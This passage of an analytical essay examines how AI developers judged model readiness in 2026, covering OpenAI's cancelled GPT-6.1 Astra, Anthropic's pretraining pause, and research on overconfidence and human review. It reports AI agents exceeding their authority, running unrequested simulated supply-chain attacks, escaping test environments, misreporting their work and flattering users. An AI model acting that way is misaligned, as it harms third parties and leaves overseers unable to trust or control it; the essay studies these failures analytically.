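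However, GPT-6 Astra also exceeded its scope in testing. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a pre-release version in a simulation, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software other people rely on) that nobody had requested, against targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The Next Web reported these results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Some outlets have attributed them to GPT-6.1 Astra, perhaps because the institute published them on the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation.

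The institute's figures make it harder to interpret the reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, though they do not measure how often the released GPT-6 Astra oversteps in ordinary use. If OpenAI's standard was "no worse than GPT-6 Astra", it depended on GPT-6 Astra being acceptable. If the standard was absolute, OpenAI must have judged that GPT-6 Astra met it, and outsiders would need both models' scores to assess that judgement.

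### What Anthropic announced in November

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. On 30 November he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes legislation and describes the measures Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Three of those measures hold models back at different stages.

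| Stage | What Anthropic is holding back | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training | Its next model, from November to January at the earliest | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on security and alignment |
| General release | New frontier models | Anthropic is better at detecting misuse |
| Use in AI research | Each new model that advances the frontier | 14 days have passed since training |

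In delaying pretraining, Anthropic was judging its own readiness, since the model does not exist yet. It wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy. It also wanted better alignment, meaning behaviour in line with human intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to this work and more than 100 others were moving, including senior leaders from the teams that build the models. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 internal security problems and moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computing clusters, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

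Accounts differ on how broad the release pause was. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause on the general release of new advanced models, while Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says Anthropic had postponed some launches. Either way, existing products stayed on sale. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay.

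The 14-day wait is an experiment meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. During the wait, Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it. He hopes the wait will give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

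How much this slows Anthropic depends on how much better the new model is. If the model would make researchers 20% faster, then in 14 days without it they would do 14 days' work instead of 16.8, a loss of 2.8 days. In a 90-day wait, they would lose 18 days' work. If the model would double their speed, they would lose 14 days' work in a 14-day wait. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI is speeding up research the most, which is when Amodei thinks a limit matters most.

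### How large the delay was

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data gives this some support. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. At that pace, six weeks of lost progress equals about twelve weeks at the old rate. But a note in the essay, reported by UA.News, acknowledges that smaller-scale research continued and would make up part of the delay.

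*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software developer's blog Tech Trenches, makes the most detailed criticism. It objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. It also compares the six-week delay with Anthropic's earlier delay of Mythos, from February to June. By Amodei's account, Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead because of that earlier delay.

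A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the winter on later stages of training anyway, in which case the pause would be an ordinary gap between projects. Another commenter replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The staff transfers also suggest that something changed, because a company does not need to move senior leaders to safety work to fill a gap in its schedule.

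Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, is better evidence that the delay was real. Tech Trenches found that the prospectus already listed among its risks that the company had "recently" delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, so few companies would invent a delay there to impress the public. The prospectus does not show whether six weeks was long enough.

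### Better procedures

OpenAI's procedures may have improved, since its new tests seem to have affected a release decision. After the GPT-4o update, the company promised to treat problems with deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch even when other results looked good. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise. But in August OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol despite a threefold rise in policy-breaking replies in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI has not published its thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had become stricter by September or held deception and overreach to a different standard than self-harm replies.

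Anthropic says it raised its standard for training new models, and it backed this with staff and security work. But its condition for starting in January is that it be satisfied with its own progress, which outsiders cannot test. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. These experiments could still improve Anthropic's procedure, but only if the company records what it learns from each wait and changes the rule accordingly.

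### Pressure after the summer's incidents

OpenAI was under heavy pressure when it cancelled the release, and it would have found it hard to defend releasing an agent known to exceed its authority that week. Its agents had broken into outside systems during the summer, and it had paused tool use by its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Florida's attorney general had also asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

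It is hard to tell whether OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of outside pressure or better judgement, since it also learned from the incidents. The model's tendency to exceed its authority resembled what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face, so a developer that had learned from the July incidents would have taken it more seriously even without outside scrutiny. It would help to know whether OpenAI decided to test for this tendency before the attack or only afterwards.

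Amodei denied that an incident, or even a credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the pretraining delay. His denial does not rule out that the summer's events influenced the decision. Rumours circulated over the weekend before the essay that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. According to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, the company said on 1 December that it had found a way to undo one type of encryption, but with no practical consequences for today's security systems. The November rumours could not have caused a delay that was already in the October prospectus, although Anthropic might have known of the result earlier.

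### Commercial and political interest

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day of the essay and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. The company had listed on 19 November, in an offering that raised $81 billion. The rise is weak evidence that the pause was good business. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay, so only part of the announcement was new. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced some funds to buy. Investors' approval would also be little evidence of Amodei's motives, unless he had expected it.

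The delay could still have done little commercial harm to either company. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. Its customers already had new models, and an agent that misreported its work might have driven some of them away. However, Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI announced the cancellation, so if the motive was commercial advantage, it was a long-term advantage.

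Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays the political objection to the laws that Amodei wants. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, argued that rules for leading developers would suit companies with "armies of lawyers" and help them keep others out. He also complained that Amodei says nothing about how to control the regulators. Amodei's proposal partly addresses the objection by exempting smaller companies. But a small company would face the full cost of complying as it approached the frontier, just when it became a serious competitor.

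Anthropic's lobbying strengthens this suspicion. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. The November essay instead proposes a regulator that can block dangerous models, and says states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic had said in October that it would revise the bill's language on state law, so it may have changed its mind, but the two proposals would constrain the company very differently.

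People worried about AI risk also criticised Anthropic, saying it did too little. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on 2 December, doubted that the proposed tests and audits would have any force, and wanted a better argument that Anthropic can build AI safely at all. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, had argued the day before the essay that Anthropic was racing to build the most capable AI it could control, and planned to then pause and use its lead for safety research. CA23 expected that lead to be less than a month.

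A lead that small would disappear during a six-week delay if rivals carried on, as Google did. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claimed first place for the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, on an index of coding agents. Anthropic therefore seems to have given up more by delaying, which makes the delay harder to explain as pure self-interest. Google's releases do not show that it was careless. Its models may have passed tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, or Google may have accepted risks that Anthropic would not.

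### Why a withheld model does not prove good judgement

People eventually see the harm if a developer releases a bad model, but nobody sees what a withheld model would have done. They therefore can't tell from the outcome whether withholding it prevented harm or only caused a needless delay.

A single cancellation is evidence that a developer is willing to give up a release, but not that it can tell which models to withhold. Suppose two developers each build 100 models, ten of which would cause serious harm, and each withholds ten. The first has good tests, and eight of the models it withholds are harmful. The second chooses at random and catches one. An outsider who counts cancellations will think them equally careful, even though the first releases two harmful models and the second releases nine.

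The Challenger launch shows why it matters that a delay hides what would have happened without it. If Thiokol's engineers had won the argument, NASA would have waited for warmer weather and the shuttle would probably have flown safely. Managers could then have complained that the delay was unnecessary. At the estimated 13% risk of disaster, the cold launch would have had an 87% chance of succeeding, but waiting would still have been the better decision. The quality of the decision depended on the evidence available that night, which the Presidential Commission could examine because NASA and Thiokol had to hand it over.

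The equivalent evidence for GPT-6.1 Astra would be its test results, those of GPT-6 Astra for comparison, and the standard OpenAI had set beforehand. Later GPT-6 models built on the same base can provide only indirect evidence. If they overstep their instructions in ordinary use, OpenAI was right to worry but wrong to think it had repaired the fault. If they behave well, the repair may have worked, or the original fault may have been less serious than the tests suggested.

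## What the cases share and where they differ

Of the seven cases, OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a developer stopping a release because of contrary evidence. In the other six, somebody usually had evidence against the view that the system was ready, or could have collected it, but it did not change the decision in time.

| Case | Source of confidence | Contrary evidence at the time | Who held it | Why it did or did not prevail | How the error came to light |
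|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | A variant's place on a leaderboard | The released version was a different model | The team that built both | Unknown, because Meta's internal records are private | Outsiders noticed the variant's name, and LMArena ranked the released version |
| Watson for Oncology | A quiz-show win, a famous partner and high agreement rates | Unsafe recommendations, and no data on patients' outcomes | IBM's specialists and some customers | A rigorous study could have hurt sales | Journalists reported on IBM's internal slides |
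| GPT-4o update | Good test scores and users' approval | The model felt slightly off | Expert testers | OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval | Users complained within days |
| Coding tools | Benchmark scores and developers' own sense of speed | Flawed tests, and code that maintainers would reject | Hardly anyone, until researchers checked | Few people had looked for it | Audits, maintainers' reviews and a randomised trial |
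| Space shuttles | Safe returns despite known damage | Burnt seals and foam strikes | Engineers | The engineers had to prove that flying was dangerous | The loss of two shuttles |
| Escaped agents | Trust in the isolation of the test environments | Alerts at OpenAI, unread transcripts at Anthropic | On-call staff at OpenAI, nobody at Anthropic | It did not reach the people deciding | A security alert, searches of old records and outside researchers |
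| GPT-6.1 Astra | Better completion of long tasks | The model overstepped its authority more often | OpenAI's own researchers | It prevailed, perhaps helped by outside pressure | Tests before release |

No decision-maker in these cases is on record saying a system was ready because the company had more money or computing power. Zuckerberg boasted about Meta's cluster, but Meta held back Behemoth, which had the same resources. IBM had a large budget, but its claims to hospitals concerned Watson's abilities. The cases are much better evidence of misplaced trust in scores and trouble-free records than of misplaced trust in resources. If resources also produce overconfidence, they probably do so less directly, for instance by making leaders surer of their own judgement or less attentive to rivals.

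The cases also differ in what the decision-makers knew. OpenAI knew about its testers' doubts over GPT-4o but misjudged them. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, never heard about the argument over Challenger's seals, and nobody at Anthropic had read the transcripts that recorded the break-ins. Less confidence would have helped Aldrich and Anthropic only if it had led them to look for problems.

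### How an advantage becomes a belief in readiness

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, tested whether people overlook the strength of their competitors. Players decided, without seeing one another's choices, whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of winners. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and the rest lost $10 each. In some rounds the ranks were random, and in others they depended on skill at puzzles or trivia.

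According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises such trials, the entrants' combined profit averaged $16.87 a round when ranks were random and −$1.56 when they depended on skill. The entrants lost money overall in 6% of the random rounds and 42% of the skill rounds. Each entrant beyond the market's capacity costs the group $10, so about two more people must have entered in the skill rounds on average. The excess was larger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would affect their pay. They seem to have overlooked that everyone else in the room had volunteered for the same reason.

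A developer that has hired excellent researchers could make the same mistake if its rivals have too. But the experiment is about overplacement, and a company can overrate its rank without thinking that its product is ready. Later experiments also found that people crowd into markets with easy tasks and stay out of those with difficult ones, as Moore and Healy's theory predicts. Building a leading AI model is difficult, so the theory gives little reason to expect developers to overplace themselves. The excess entry might instead occur because people like uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent, even if they do not overrate their chances. One experiment designed to separate the two explanations supported the second.

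The evidence that executives are too sure of their forecasts is better. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from executives over ten years. Each executive gave a range meant to have an 80% chance of containing the actual return. The ranges contained it only 36% of the time. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the ranges needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain the return 80% of the time.

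The 13,300 tests were not independent, because executives who answered in the same period were predicting the same return. Ten years contain only ten separate yearly returns, so a few unusual years could account for much of the gap. Even so, executives' ranges were least accurate in periods of high uncertainty, when a realistic forecaster would have given much wider ones. Executives who were overprecise about the stock market were also overprecise about their own firms, which makes the result more relevant to a product launch. But they had no special advantage in predicting the market, so the study doesn't show that an advantage makes people more overprecise.

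Research on power comes closer to that question. Fast and colleagues (2012), in *Power and overconfident decision making*, report five experiments in which people who felt powerful made overconfident decisions and lost money. Three created the feeling by having participants recall an episode from their own lives, another measured participants' power at work, and the last assigned participants to high- or low-power roles. The effect depended on people feeling powerful, and disappeared when their power was not on their minds.

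Powerful people may also take less advice. *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reports four experiments in which people who felt powerful discounted advice from experts as well as from novices. Four studies by other researchers, published in 2011, found a similar pattern. In one, professionals who felt more powerful took less advice, according to their coworkers' ratings. In another, participants with more power made less accurate final judgements.

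A later study weakens some of this evidence. It was preregistered (its method and analysis were fixed in advance), and 283 people did a recall task modelled on the one Fast and colleagues had used. Those who remembered having power did not feel more powerful than the others. A more detailed version of the task did increase the feeling, by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The study did not examine overconfidence, so it casts doubt on the method of the first three experiments but not on the two that used actual jobs or assigned roles.

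The research on advice has a separate problem. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research* describes how a group of her co-authors began reviewing their joint work after concerns arose about the data in some of her research. On the website Many Co-Authors, they report where the data for each paper came from, though nobody has vetted their answers. This is not evidence against the 2012 paper in particular, but for now it is safer to rely on the 2011 studies.

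All these experiments concern power over other people rather than an advantage in computing power over a competitor, so they are more relevant to the relationship between a senior manager and the engineers who bring her bad news. Thiokol's managers outranked Boisjoly and overrode him, as one would expect from the research, but they also had a customer to please.

### Why the belief lasts

A near miss is an event that could have ended in failure but by luck did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations learn little from near misses because they count them as successes. In one study, students and NASA staff judged a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In another study, all participants saw the same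 data on past failures, but those who also read a paragraph about near misses made riskier choices.

How people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) describes studies in which people made decisions about hazards such as a hurricane or a storm threatening an oil rig. Participants took more risks if they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but became more careful if they saw it as one that almost happened. Thiokol could have interpreted the January 1985 shuttle flight, on which hot gas got past one O-ring and the next one held, as showing either that the backup worked or that only one ring had prevented a disaster.

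Leaders may influence which view people take. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research on faults during NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. The agency was better at recognising near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. However, leaders may emphasise safety most when everyone is already alert, such as after an accident, so the emphasis may not have caused the improvement.

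A mistaken belief could also last longer if organisations learn less from success than from failure. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai studied companies and agencies that launch rockets into orbit. They found that the chance of a successful launch rose with the number of past failures, and that organisations learned more from failures than from successes.

This finding may partly be a statistical illusion. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) simulated 1,000 attempts with a fixed 1% chance of failure, so no learning could take place. They then applied the usual method, which predicts each result from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. In their example, each past failure appeared to reduce the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points, a statistically significant effect.

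A much smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose eight independent attempts produce three successes, a failure, three more successes and another failure. Attempts 1 to 4 have no earlier failures, and attempts 5 to 8 have one. Each failure ends a group, so it comes when the number of past successes is highest for that group. Fitting a straight line within the groups therefore gives an increase of 30 percentage points in the chance of failure for every past success. Attempts 5 to 8 follow more successes than attempts 1 to 4 but fail no more often. To account for this, the method estimates that the first failure cut the chance of another by 90 points, even though it had no effect on later attempts.

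The significance tests should also give a false positive about 5% of the time, but in these simulations they did so closer to half the time. Bennett and Snyder then used a method without these faults on liver transplant data to test whether a failed operation made the next few go better, and found little evidence that it did. They did not reanalyse the rocket data, so Madsen and Desai may still be right, but their result is much weaker evidence than it first appeared.

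If failures are rare, even a rational organisation should change its mind less after a success than after a failure. A safe shuttle flight makes the NASA managers' risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 about 1% more credible relative to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, whereas a lost shuttle makes the engineers' estimate 1,000 times more credible relative to the managers'. It would take about 690 safe flights in a row to cancel out the evidence from one loss. The error at NASA was to treat each safe flight as much stronger evidence of safety than it was.

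Escalation of commitment may have kept the Watson project at MD Anderson going, but experiments on it have had mixed results. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played managers investing a company's money. Some were personally responsible for an earlier investment and others were not, and that investment had gone either well or badly. Students committed the most additional money when they were responsible for an investment that had gone badly.

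Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues' *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into more promising projects. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. The research archive FORRT lists another attempt, from 2022, as mixed. A review of over 160 studies did find strong evidence for the broader claim that people persist more after spending more. But most experiments use imaginary money, and *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that almost none have tested the effect of personal responsibility with real consequences.

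Testing whether escalation explains MD Anderson's twelve contract extensions would require its managers' written forecasts at each extension. If the expected completion date kept slipping while their confidence stayed the same, escalation would be a more likely explanation than managers judging the project afresh each time and finding it promising.

People who share a stake in a project may also have a reason to deny bad news together. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou models people who feel pleasure or distress now about what they expect later, and who can choose to ignore bad news. In his model, denial spreads when one person's denial makes things worse for the others.

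For example, suppose two managers have staked their careers on the same product. If one ignores a serious fault and keeps spending, the eventual loss will be larger for both. The truth is then more painful for the other manager to admit, so she has more reason to ignore it too. If her colleague's optimism instead made the loss smaller, the truth would be easier to face and the denial would not spread. The model also implies that in a hierarchy, denial tends to pass from leaders to their staff, because leaders' decisions have the largest effect on everyone else's prospects.

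The theory suggests that people who can leave should find it easier to be realistic. Andrew Norden gave his critical presentations on Watson shortly before he left IBM, which is consistent with this, but he may equally have left because he was already critical. The theory is also a mathematical model, so it isn't evidence of what happened at any particular company.

### Error, exaggeration or gamble

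A company can announce that an unready system is ready for different reasons. It may overestimate the system. It may know the system isn't ready and exaggerate to impress customers or investors. Or it may know the risk is high and gamble because it expects a rival to get there first.

A gamble can be rational for the company without any overconfidence. Suppose a release will earn 100 if it works and comes before a rival's, and 30 if it works but comes second, while a serious fault will cost the company 150. The company correctly believes that there is a 20% chance of a serious fault. If it releases now, it will be first, and its average return is

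0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 50

A month's delay would let the company find and repair any fault, but a rival might release first. If the chance of that is q, waiting is worth 100 − 70q on average. Releasing now is worth more on average once q is above 5/7, or about 71%. The calculation leaves out users, who may suffer much of the harm from a fault. The company could therefore be perfectly calibrated and still make a choice that is bad for everyone else.

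A private forecast from before the release would be the best evidence of which explanation is right. Suppose the evidence supported a 20% chance of a serious fault. An overconfident company might have written down 2%. A company that gambled would have written 20% and released the product anyway, and one that exaggerated would have written 20% but told its customers 2%. Exaggeration and gambling often go together, since a company that knowingly releases a risky product has a reason to hide the risk.

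A company that expects trouble is also more likely to prepare for failure by keeping the old version ready, buying insurance or limiting the first release to a few customers. But these preparations are ordinary good practice, so they show only that the company took the possibility of failure seriously. Evidence that it accepted a higher risk whenever a competitor was about to launch would point more strongly to a gamble.

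How a company reacts to the prospect of a better test also matters. A company that sincerely believes in its product should expect a fair test to help sales, though it may think the test unnecessary. Norden's warning that a rigorous study of Watson could embarrass IBM suggests that he, at least, expected a bad result. John Kelly also praised the product after the critical slides had circulated, although it's not certain that he had seen them. Together, the warning and the praise make IBM the best candidate for deliberate exaggeration among the seven cases.

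The programmers in METR's 2025 trial are the clearest case of an honest mistake, because they had no product to sell and misjudged their own speed both before and after the trial. It is harder to tell whether the GPT-4o update and Llama 4 involved honest mistakes, because no internal forecast for either is public.

The METR trial shows that people can be overconfident without exaggerating to anyone, and the slides suggest that a company can exaggerate while many of its managers know it is doing so. Neither case settles whether organisations that exaggerate in public come to believe their own claims. This could happen without self-deception. The people who wrote a flattering claim know its limits, but they move to other jobs, and their successors and colleagues in other departments may know the product mainly from its advertising. If so, belief in the claim should be strongest among the people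 furthest from the testing. Zuckerberg's anger after the Llama 4 release would fit this account if he had believed the published results.

### Cases chosen because they went wrong

Six of the seven cases are included because something went wrong or because researchers found a gap between a score and actual use, so they cannot show how often confidence based on an advantage leads to failure. Suppose that 20 out of 200 releases fail, and that managers had pointed to their lead on a benchmark in 18 of those 20. If managers had done the same in 162 of the 180 successful releases, the failure rate would be 10% with or without a claimed lead. If they had done so in only 90 of the successful releases, the failure rate would be 17% with a claimed lead and 2% without one. Someone who studied only the 20 failures could not distinguish these situations.

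The cases here leave out releases that went well despite a developer's confidence. The managers on the Challenger teleconference made the same mistake when they considered only the flights with damaged seals. NASA had records of its other flights, but most successful releases are never investigated, so there are no equivalent records to fill the gap.

The objection is weaker against some cases. METR recruited its programmers before anyone knew how accurate their forecasts would be, and the executives in the study by Ben-David and colleagues were likewise not selected for bad forecasts. Both groups were substantially overconfident on average, so overconfidence does not appear only when researchers pick out disasters. Neither study measured how often overconfidence leads a company to release a product too early.

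Hindsight creates a different problem, because once people know that Challenger broke up, a memo about its seals stands out from all the paperwork on hazards that never caused an accident. The table above has the same bias, since it has a column for contrary evidence but none for the favourable evidence that decision-makers also had. A reasonable person who saw the favourable results as well could have found OpenAI's decision about the GPT-4o update difficult.

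Documents written before the outcome are less vulnerable to hindsight bias than later recollections. Thiokol's engineers named cold as the danger before Challenger's launch, so the statisticians who later estimated the risk were testing a concern the engineers had already raised. But the accounts of what OpenAI's testers said come from after the rollback, when people knew the doubts had been justified, so they may have remembered the warnings as clearer than they were.

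Even a clear warning in an old document does not show that managers should have acted on it, because they may have received many equally clear warnings about things that turned out to be harmless. The best check would be to give all the evidence, including the favourable results, to experts who do not know the outcome. This is hardly possible for Challenger, because most experts would recognise the case, but it could work for less famous decisions.

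### When an advantage or a quick release is justified

Resources and benchmark scores predict capability, so someone who knows nothing else about two systems should usually expect the one with the better score or the richer developer to be more capable. A developer can also reasonably expect its next system to be good because its last several were.

These predictions can be correct without settling whether a particular system should be deployed. Suppose 60% of systems from well-funded developers meet a hospital's safety standard, compared with 30% from other developers. The hospital then has a good reason to test the well-funded developers' systems first, because they are twice as likely to be ready. But 40% of them still fail the standard, and the hospital cannot tell from the developers' budgets which ones will fail.

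Delaying a release can also do harm, which a list of bad releases doesn't show. Suppose a diagnostic system would prevent 100 deaths a month, but might have a fault that would cause 500 deaths before anyone noticed. Another month of testing would reveal the fault. If the chance of the fault is 10%, releasing immediately would cause 50 deaths on average and prevent 100, so it is better than waiting. Waiting is better only if the chance is above 20%.

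Overconfidence does not always lead to the wrong decision. If the managers in this example put the chance of a fault at 5% when it is really 15%, they are badly overconfident but still right to release. If the chance is really 30%, their release causes 150 deaths on average to save 100 lives. A developer most needs an accurate estimate when the risk may be close to the level at which the decision would change.

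Even if the cases are atypical, they refute the claim that a good score or a long safe record guarantees readiness, because one counterexample is enough and they provide several. The shuttle record is also strong evidence that an organisation with skilled engineers and formal reviews can misread its own safe flights for years. It is unknown how often AI developers make comparable mistakes. The research gives good reason to expect their executives to make overprecise forecasts, but only weak reason to expect that having more resources than rivals makes those forecasts worse.

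## Methods for making a readiness judgement more accurate

A company can adopt procedures that make a release depend less on how confident its managers feel, even if it struggles to make them better forecasters. Most of the evidence for these procedures comes from other fields, such as road building and medicine, and some of it applies to AI releases better than the rest.

### Deciding in advance what a result will mean

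A launch-blocking criterion should name the test, the sample size, the threshold and what will happen if the system fails. For an agent that edits customers' files, a company might write this before testing:

> The team runs the release candidate once on each of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from last month's customer requests. If the candidate changes a file outside its assigned folder in five or more tasks, the head of product postpones the release. The team may test again only after a repair, and only on 1,000 new tasks.

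The threshold depends on the failure rate the company will accept. Suppose it wants to block any agent that makes this mistake in 1% of tasks or more, so it passes only agents that make the mistake in four or fewer of the 1,000 tasks. An agent with a rate of exactly 1% would fail ten tasks on average and have only a 3% chance of passing. An agent with a rate of 0.2% would pass 95% of the time.

Suppose the candidate fails seven tasks. The managers look at the seven cases, find that most did little damage, and decide to accept them. They may be sincere, but a company that would accept seven failures after seeing them is using a different test from the one it wrote down. An agent with a 1% failure rate passes the new test 22% of the time instead of 3%. If the managers would find a reason to accept any number of failures, the agent always passes.

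Repeating the test until the agent passes has a similar effect. With five attempts, the same agent would have about a 14% chance of passing at least once.

Sometimes the threshold is wrong, for instance if all seven files were temporary ones that nobody needed. The company can then rewrite the criterion and test the agent on new tasks. It should not use the same seven failures both to choose the new threshold and to show that the agent meets it.

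Even a well-written criterion covers only the failures somebody thought of. OpenAI had launch-blocking criteria when it updated GPT-4o, but none for sycophancy. Someone also has to enforce the criterion. Before the Challenger disaster, Lawrence Mulloy repeatedly waived a launch constraint.

### Choosing how much human review an agent needs

Many organisations will have a person check some of an AI agent's work, so they cannot judge whether the arrangement is good enough from the agent's accuracy alone. In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI, describe Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), a framework for measuring the whole arrangement. The user sets a reliability target, and the procedure finds the cheapest amount of human review that meets it.

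The researchers tried the method on clinical audits, in which an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Sixteen AI systems each audited 750 cases, giving a verdict and a percentage confidence for each case. The researchers used 375 of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system. Verdicts at or above the threshold would stand, and a clinician would review the others. The researchers then tested the thresholds, unchanged, on the other 375 cases.

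Let c be the share of verdicts that stand without review, a the accuracy of those verdicts, and h the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right. The reliability of the agent and clinician together is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

The researchers set the target at 76% and assumed that h was 90%. These are the results for three systems, with the accuracy of the accepted verdicts worked out from the formula:

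| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to review | Accuracy of accepted verdicts | Combined reliability | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 84% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 78% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 75% | 76.2% | 72.5% |

Without review, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 differed by only one correct verdict across 375 cases. But a clinician would have to review 392 of every 1,000 GPT-5.4 verdicts, compared with 296 of every 1,000 from Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's confidence better indicated when it was wrong, so the threshold sent more of its mistakes to the clinician.

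GLM-5.2 was more accurate than either, and its combined reliability was just above the target. It still did not qualify, because READY requires the lower bound, not just the estimate, to reach the target. A manager who saw the 76.2% first might have been tempted to count it as a pass.

The results also show why a developer should leave a safety margin. Across a range of targets, 46% of the thresholds chosen to only just meet the target on the first set of cases also met it on the second. When the researchers required thresholds to exceed the target by five percentage points on the first set, 95% met it on the second. The threshold that looks best on one set of cases usually does well partly by luck, as does the highest of many LMArena scores. The lower bound is also a stricter test than the estimate.

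The researchers chose to compare Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 because the two models have similar accuracy but different confidence signals, so the comparison is an illustration. A better signal does not always reduce the review needed to meet a given reliability target. Qwen-3.7-Plus had a better signal than the equally accurate MiniMax-M3, but it needed clinician review for 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3. The nearest threshold available for Qwen made it more reliable than the target required.

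A bigger weakness is that the 90% is an assumption. Nobody measured how well clinicians reviewed the cases, and the cases an agent is unsure about may be hard for people too. Chatrath and colleagues therefore calculate how accurate the reviewers have to be. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if they got only 68% of its cases right, but GPT-5.6-Luna would need 89%. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that human review can exist in name only when reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to disagree with the AI system.

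The assumption also limits how high the target can go. At a target of 85%, the five-point margin meant that the thresholds had to reach 90% on the first set, which is what the researchers assumed clinicians would achieve alone. At that target, every system needed review for more than 90% of cases.

READY suits work that a person can check before anyone acts on it. It is harder to use for an agent that might delete a database halfway through a task, because a reviewer who steps in changes what the agent does next. The developer then has to run the agent under each review policy to see the policy's effect, instead of recalculating from saved results.

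### Whether the tests are enough to decide

A strict criterion can still measure the wrong thing. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) proposes a way to check for this, which is to group all candidates with identical test results. If the right decision is the same for every candidate in a group, the results are enough to make it. If a group contains one candidate that should go ahead and one that should not, telling them apart requires a new measurement, because no further analysis of the same results can do it.

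An honest version of GPT-4o and a flattering one could have had the same scores for mathematics, coding and safety, so those scores, however high, could not have justified releasing either version.

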